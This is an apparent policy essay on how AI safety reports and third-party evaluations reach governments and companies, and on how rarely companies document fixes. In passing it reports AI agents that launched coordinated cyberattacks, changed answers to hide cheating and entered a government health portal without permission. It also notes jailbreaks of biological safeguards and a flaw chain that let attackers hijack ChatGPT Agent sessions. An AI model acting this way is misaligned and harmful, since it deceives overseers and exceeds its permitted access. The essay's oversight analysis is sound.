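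The report makes no policy recommendations because Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to act on their own communities' values while working from the same science. There is probably also a practical reason, since China, the UK, India and Saudi Arabia all nominated panel members and would find it much harder to support a report that recommended how to regulate. The drawback is that a minister who wants to know what to do about AI and hacking learns only that broad restrictions may hamper defenders and weak ones may help attackers.

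### One finding, from test to government

A result from the Virology Capabilities Test shows what happens to test findings as they are summarised for policymakers. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the test in April 2025. It has 322 questions, combining text and images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

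The o3 model outscored nearly all the experts but still got more than half the questions wrong. Its percentile compares it with people, but doesn't show how reliable its advice would be for someone following it. The test also didn't involve any laboratory work.

In the chapter on biological risks, Bengio and colleagues write that o3 could outperform 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is accurate but omits the model's score of 43.8%. They repeat the 94% figure in the chapter's key points and warn that its meaning for real risk is very uncertain, because weapons also require materials and equipment and because studies of real novices are difficult to run. The executive summary gives no figure. It describes models that can supply "expert-level laboratory instructions" and companies that added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices.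 This description is probably better for a busy reader than the percentage alone, which is easy to mistake for a measure of danger.

Götting was also one of the report's informal reviewers. His review makes a factual mistake about the test less likely, but it isn't an independent opinion of the test's quality.

The finding's influence on governments is harder to establish. Australia's industry department presents the edition by Bengio and colleagues on its website as scientific information to support policymaking. This shows that officials endorse the report, but not that they have acted on it. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that includes expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction among the catastrophic risks a developer must manage. The virology test is direct evidence about that kind of help, but Illinois largely copied California's law, which was in force before the 2026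 edition came out. The threshold in President Trump's June order on testing does not depend on skill in virology.

A synthesis may influence which facts officials accept more than it influences any particular law. That influence would be useful, but it is almost impossible to measure because the same officials also read the original studies, hear from companies and talk to their own testing institutes.

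### A statement that went out of date

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks "but cannot yet execute them autonomously". Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In experiments, AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so it was at least two months old when their statement appeared.

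In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. On September 23, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" and changed their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's much harder Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts.

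The February statement was a fair summary of the published evidence, but it was out of date after about five months. Bengio and colleagues also said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. That still holds, because nobody was defending the network in Zero Energy. But an official who relied on the February edition in August would have prepared for human attackers with AI assistants and overlooked agents acting without instructions.

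The February edition's remark about encryption is also out of date. It gave breaking encryption as an example of a task that required abilities AI systems lacked. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #87*, Anthropic and OpenAI each said in early December that they had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help secure internet traffic. Finding a flaw is different from reading somebody's messages, but officials can no longer assume that AI has little to contribute to breaking encryption.

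Writing and review account for only part of the delay, because incidents can also be disclosed late. Xinhua's *综述丨前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a monthly round-up by the Chinese state news agency, reports that an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system without permission in June. The Australian government says OpenAI didn't notify it until September. Writers couldn't have included the incident before then, because even the affected government didn't know about it.

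### Shorter updates

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer in 2025, explained that one report a year could not keep up with the field and introduced shorter Key Updates. When the report's first edition came out, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications, but nine months later millions of people used them daily.

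The first of these updates appeared on October 15 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). The second, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. Each addresses far fewer subjects than a full edition, so the writers can finish it sooner while keeping the expert input and the backing of the same governments. Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the 2026 edition in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

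The updates help, but the first came nine months after the edition it updated. With the same delay, an update to the February 2026 edition would appear in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

The writers could instead publish a correction whenever an event overturns one of their main statements. This would be quicker, but each correction would have to rely on what was known at the time. In July, most of the information about the Hugging Face attack came from the companies involved, and METR didn't publish its investigation until August. A brief notice that a statement was under review would avoid this problem and at least warn officials not to rely on that statement.

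### The UN panel, AISI and the OECD

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The Assembly had confirmed the 40 members by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (SpaceDaily). They serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies (CADE). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

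The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, less than five months after the summit and days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027, and the panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects in between. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and differ, to give governments a basis for their discussions.

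In the UN panel's version of the evidence dilemma, as relayed by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". This version omits the danger of acting too early and entrenching a bad rule. Read alone, it is an argument for acting sooner, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe a choice between two risks.

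Officials may also give too much weight to agreement between the two bodies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites both in a single note. But the two bodies have the same chair and review much of the same research, so the second report is only partly an independent check on the first.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, instead draws on two years of the institute's own tests of more than 30 models, so it can compare models tested in a consistent way. For example, AISI's experts took minutes to find a general method of getting round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and several hours to do the same for a model released six months later. They eventually succeeded with every system they tested. Such a comparison would be hard to make from published papers, because teams vary in their methods and in how much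 effort they put in. The weakness is that readers depend on a single institute, which keeps many of its tests private.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gives policy advice as well as evidence. Its members adopted AI principles in 2019. It helped Bengio and colleagues write four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to much faster progress, and it collects AI incidents from news reports. News arrives much faster than reviewed research, but the collection would not have included the incident with the agent in the Australian health portal until someone made it public.

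| | Origin | Method | Speed | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Review of published research | Roughly yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Nominate advisers, who have no veto |
| UN panel | General Assembly, 2025 | Assessment of research in seven areas | Yearly, with briefs in between | Confirm the members |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI, 2025 | The institute's own tests | First edition covered two years of testing | A government body writes it |
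| OECD | Member countries | Scenarios, incident data and policy analysis | Varies, fastest for incidents | Members adopt its recommendations |
| IPCC | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Review of published research | Full assessment every five to seven years | Approve the summary line by line |

### The comparison with climate science

The last row of the table covers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which supporters of both AI reports often hold up as a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that experience with climate change shows that a shared, science-based understanding is a valuable first step towards collective action. SpaceDaily likewise describes the UN panel as an attempt to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming.

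All three bodies review existing research and describe policy choices without telling governments which to make. The IPCC also makes its wording less vague by giving its terms numerical meanings. For example, it calls something "very likely" only if it judges the probability to be 90% or more. The writers on AI could adopt a similar scale, although they have too little data on many AI risks to justify a number.

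A larger difference is that governments negotiate the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to deny the science later, which gives the summary unusual authority. The negotiation also takes time and lets governments soften statements they dislike. Bengio and colleagues avoid both problems, but a minister can dismiss their findings more easily because no government has formally accepted them.

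Climate scientists can also use public measurements from thousands of weather stations and satellites, and well-tested physics helps them predict the effects of more carbon dioxide. In AI, much of the best evidence belongs to the companies that sell the systems, and no comparable theory predicts which abilities the next model will have.

The timetable is the part of the IPCC's approach least suited to AI. An IPCC-style assessment of AI begun in 2021 might have appeared in 2026, and it would have started from systems that predate ChatGPT. The IPCC's precision about uncertainty is a better model. Agreement on the facts may also achieve less than hoped, since global emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC's first assessment in 1990.

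### Who is missing

The 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, where developers built nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. Many American researchers and companies contributed expertise to the edition, but it had no nominee from the US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers.

The report's contributors don't all seem to share the firm public views of its chair, Bengio, who told the Security Council that AI companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks they admit to. Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, and the two have argued at length that AI will spread slowly, like other technologies. A chair with firm views might choose writers who agree with him, so their participation makes a one-sided text less likely, though it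 doesn't show that the writers gave their views the right weight. The report also carries a statement that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor.

### What the report leaves out

In 2024, before the project published its first full edition, the Carnegie Endowment praised its speed but criticised its narrow scope, limited range of participants and short mandate. A second edition has largely answered the complaint about the mandate, but the scope has become narrower. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

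Bengio and colleagues reply that a narrower report can be more rigorous about the most uncertain risks, and that the UN panel covers the broader ones. This split works if officials read both reports. A minister who reads only the Safety Report may get the impression that a possible biological attack deserves attention and a biased hiring tool doesn't, even though harm from biased hiring tools is much better documented. The report also includes little about AI's benefits, so a government can't judge from it alone whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

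### Companies' own data

Developers wrote much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues review. The report marks a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if most of its authors work for one. Its chart comparing models with experts on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons draws only on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The only recent study it cites as finding that AI substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for weapons work comes from Anthropic. A company could exaggerate such results to make its model look impressive, or play them down to avoid regulation.

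The asterisk is a simple and honest remedy, but it appears beside a reference number, where few ministers will look. It also shows only who wrote a document, so readers must judge whether the company had a reason to slant the result. When Anthropic reports that its own model helps with dangerous tasks, for example, the finding goes against the company's commercial interest, so it deserves more trust than a reassuring one would.

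Leaving out the companies' data would make the report worse, because outsiders often have nothing to replace it with. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can't build one to check the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, which carries no asterisk, shows that outsiders can still produce important evidence about a model once it is public. Evidence about unreleased models is much scarcer. A source like METR's November assessment of Anthropic could help fill this gap in a later edition, despite its redactions.

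## What companies and governments do with the findings

Outside findings can reach governments through syntheses and developers directly from evaluators, but, as *Audit Cards* notes, audits work only if they feed into decisions. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published a count of how often companies and governments had visibly responded to such findings, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* from Harvard's Belfer Center. Casper also led the 2024 paper that called black-box audits insufficient, so at least one of the researchers already thought outside scrutiny was too weak.

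### How the researchers counted responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports.

They classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. Using the industry's frameworks was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that developers have said they worry about.

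The researchers looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A fix announced only as "improved safety" would not count.

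The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The other 25 had one.

### What could explain the 86%

Companies probably responded in private to some of the 154 findings that had no public response. A company may not want to draw attention to a flaw that still exists in its older models, or may fix the problem in its next model without mentioning who found it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many findings they dealt with this way, but if it were half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%.

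In other cases, the company may never have received the finding. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that researchers lack legal protection and have no established way to report flaws. Many therefore tell nobody, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that the right engineer reads it. For a finding from August 2026, a company also had at most about three months to respond before the study came out.

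The coding also required judgement. Suppose an institute shows that people can get round a model's biological safeguards, and the company responds by monitoring suspicious accounts more closely. One coder might call this proportionate, while another might expect a change to the safeguards. Such disagreements are unlikely to overturn the main result, because the researchers would have to be wrong about 65 of the 154 findings (42%) before the share without a response fell below half.

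Unpublished findings are harder to correct for. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that contracts can also keep unfavourable findings from the public through exit clauses, which let a party leave an assessment early. The published findings could understate how responsive companies are, if companies fix most of the problems evaluators report to them privately, or overstate it, if they mainly suppress findings they don't intend to fix.

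The 86% figure therefore means that the public usually can't tell whether a company dealt with a serious outside finding, not that 86% of the dangers remain. That is still a significant failure, because developers cite outside testing as a reason to trust them. The 25 documented responses don't prove that those problems were fixed, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

A follow-up study could measure safety more directly by repeating the original tests on the companies' current models and reporting how many of the problems remain. The results would reflect fixes that companies made without announcing them and show which fixes didn't work. This approach would work best for findings with detailed logs, and it would not cover models that companies have withdrawn.

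### A flaw fixed within a day

In September 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually clear account of a fix. Testers at CAISI, the American government's testing center, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of tricking the model itself, an attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

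This account names the finder, the problem and the time the repair took, details that are missing for most of the findings in the Belfer study. But security flaws are the easiest kind to deal with. Engineers can often fix one by changing code, whereas correcting a model's tendency to deceive its users may require new training with uncertain results. Companies also have years of practice in handling security reports. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that Google paid $12 million in a single year to researchers who found flaws in its software. Such rewards barely exist for other kinds of AI flaw.

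Even a prompt fix may go unchecked. METR, for example, has not verified OpenAI's patches to the monitoring of its internal agents.

In an older case, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, recommended changes to how developers prevent misuse by the businesses that build on their models. Six months later, it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reports that none of the six had made the changes. This case concerns policies rather than a test of a model, and a company might have had good reasons to reject the advice. The review of public policies couldn't show whether a company had considered the advice and disagreed or had never read it.

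### Why governments rarely act on a finding

The Belfer researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action.

A low figure is partly to be expected, because lawmakers usually respond to a body of evidence, and one flaw in one chatbot seldom calls for a new law. Influence is also hard to trace, and a count of documented uptake can miss influence that no official recorded. For example, CAISI apparently ran tests shortly before Anthropic was forced to withdraw two models in June, but it is hard to tell whether the tests contributed to the withdrawal.

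Even so, one binding action in more than three years suggests that findings seldom reach anyone who has both the power and the duty to act. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes this gap in the United States. Testing institutes produce the science, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce rules in their own fields, but no authority connects the two. If an institute found that a general-purpose model gave dangerous medical advice, helped with fraud and discriminated against job applicants, three or more agencies might each have jurisdiction over part of the problem.

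Other countries have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, placed an evaluation requirement on the model's developer. The most common form of evaluation was self-assessment.

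Companies' internal rules don't reliably fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises some companies' safety frameworks for lacking independent audits and clear authority over decisions. An evaluator who reports a serious problem to such a company may not know who can delay the release.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at the group ControlAI, argues that evaluations rest on a broken theory of how they would bring about change, and that they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. The Belfer results give the first argument some support. The second describes the present arrangement fairly well, since outsiders have to find a flaw, publish it and then search for signs that the company did anything. But both arguments are stronger reasons to impose duties on companies after a finding than to stop testing, because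 a regulator with full power to block a release would still need to know what the model can do.

### Follow-up in aviation, medicines and accounting

In older industries, an adverse finding starts a process with deadlines. Suppose FDA inspectors find that a drug factory doesn't clean its equipment properly. They leave the company a written list of problems, and the company normally replies within 15 working days. If the violations are serious, the agency can send a warning letter, which it publishes. The company then has 15 working days to explain what it has corrected and when it will finish the rest. The FDA closes the case only after verifying the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again.

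American aviation has two useful models for acting on findings. The Federal Aviation Administration can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft or part by a deadline. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that has missed the deadline. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order repairs. But when it sends the Transportation Department a recommendation, the department must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

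The board that inspects American accounting firms uses the threat of publicity to encourage them to fix problems. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then.

| | Deadline | Proof of repair | Re-inspection | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA warning letter | 15 working days to reply | Evidence of each correction | Usually, before the FDA closes the case | Letter, and a notice when the case closes |
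| Airworthiness directive | Set for each defect | Maintenance records | Inspectors can check records, and some directives require repeated checks | The directive |
| Crash investigators' recommendation | 90 days to reply | Investigators judge the action taken | No automatic inspection | Recommendation and reply |
| Criticism of an accounting firm's controls | 12 months to fix | Firm satisfies the board | Every one to three years | Only if the firm fails to fix the problem |
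| Outside finding about an AI model | Usually none | Usually none | At the company's discretion | Varies |

The Belfer researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

The comparison has limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI abilities change quickly, and that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical trial's endpoint or the standard for an airworthy plane. AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the written manufacturing rules that FDA inspectors apply.

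### Which duties could carry over to AI

A deadline to reply would be the easiest to adopt because it doesn't require agreement on what counts as safe. The company could say that it had fixed the problem, that it would fix it by a certain date, or that it disagreed and why. Replying would take modest work. The Belfer researchers' 211 adverse findings came from 42 months of reports, or about five a month across all developers. Even if better reporting multiplied this by ten, large companies could handle that many.

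*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a rule for a proposed body that would judge who controls frontier AI. The body would show an organisation the judgement before publishing it, and would publish the organisation's unchanged response next to it. The same rule for evaluations would protect companies from unfair findings and give readers both accounts in one place.

Someone also has to receive the findings, and Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard flaw reports to every affected company. Such a center could record when each company received a report, so everyone would know when the time before the deadline began.

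Confirming that a fix worked is difficult because a model can respond differently to the same request each time. Suppose a dangerous request succeeds in 10% of independent attempts. After the company announces a fix, an evaluator tries the request 20 times and it never succeeds. Without any fix, this would still happen about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the evaluator would need at least 29 failed attempts in a row to bring the chance below 5%. The evaluator should also vary the request, since the company may have trained the model to refuse only the original wording.

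*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a fuller procedure in which the company documents its fixes, and the verifier tests them and checks that they haven't made anything else worse. This check matters because a model can become safer against one attack by refusing legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Under the proposal, an oversight body would receive the full findings and the public would get a statement.

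Re-inspection would have to happen more often than in accounting. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk, and an update can bring back an old flaw. Before each major release, the company could rerun the tests for every past serious finding, and an outside evaluator could repeat a sample of them. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 is too infrequent to replace these tests, but the auditor could check that the company had kept running them.

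*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses giving a developer a period to fix problems before the assessor returns. This could work without a new law, but an exit clause might defeat it. A developer with a bad finding could end the agreement during that period, and the public might never learn of the problem. The contract should let the assessor publish the finding if the developer leaves.

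Publishing findings needs more care for AI than for accounting, because the details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. An evaluator could announce that a serious problem remained without explaining how to exploit it. Twelve months is also too long to wait before announcing it, since the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

Airworthiness directives are the hardest to imitate. A regulator can ground a plane, and a developer can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install a safer version, so most of the follow-up on the findings has to happen before release.
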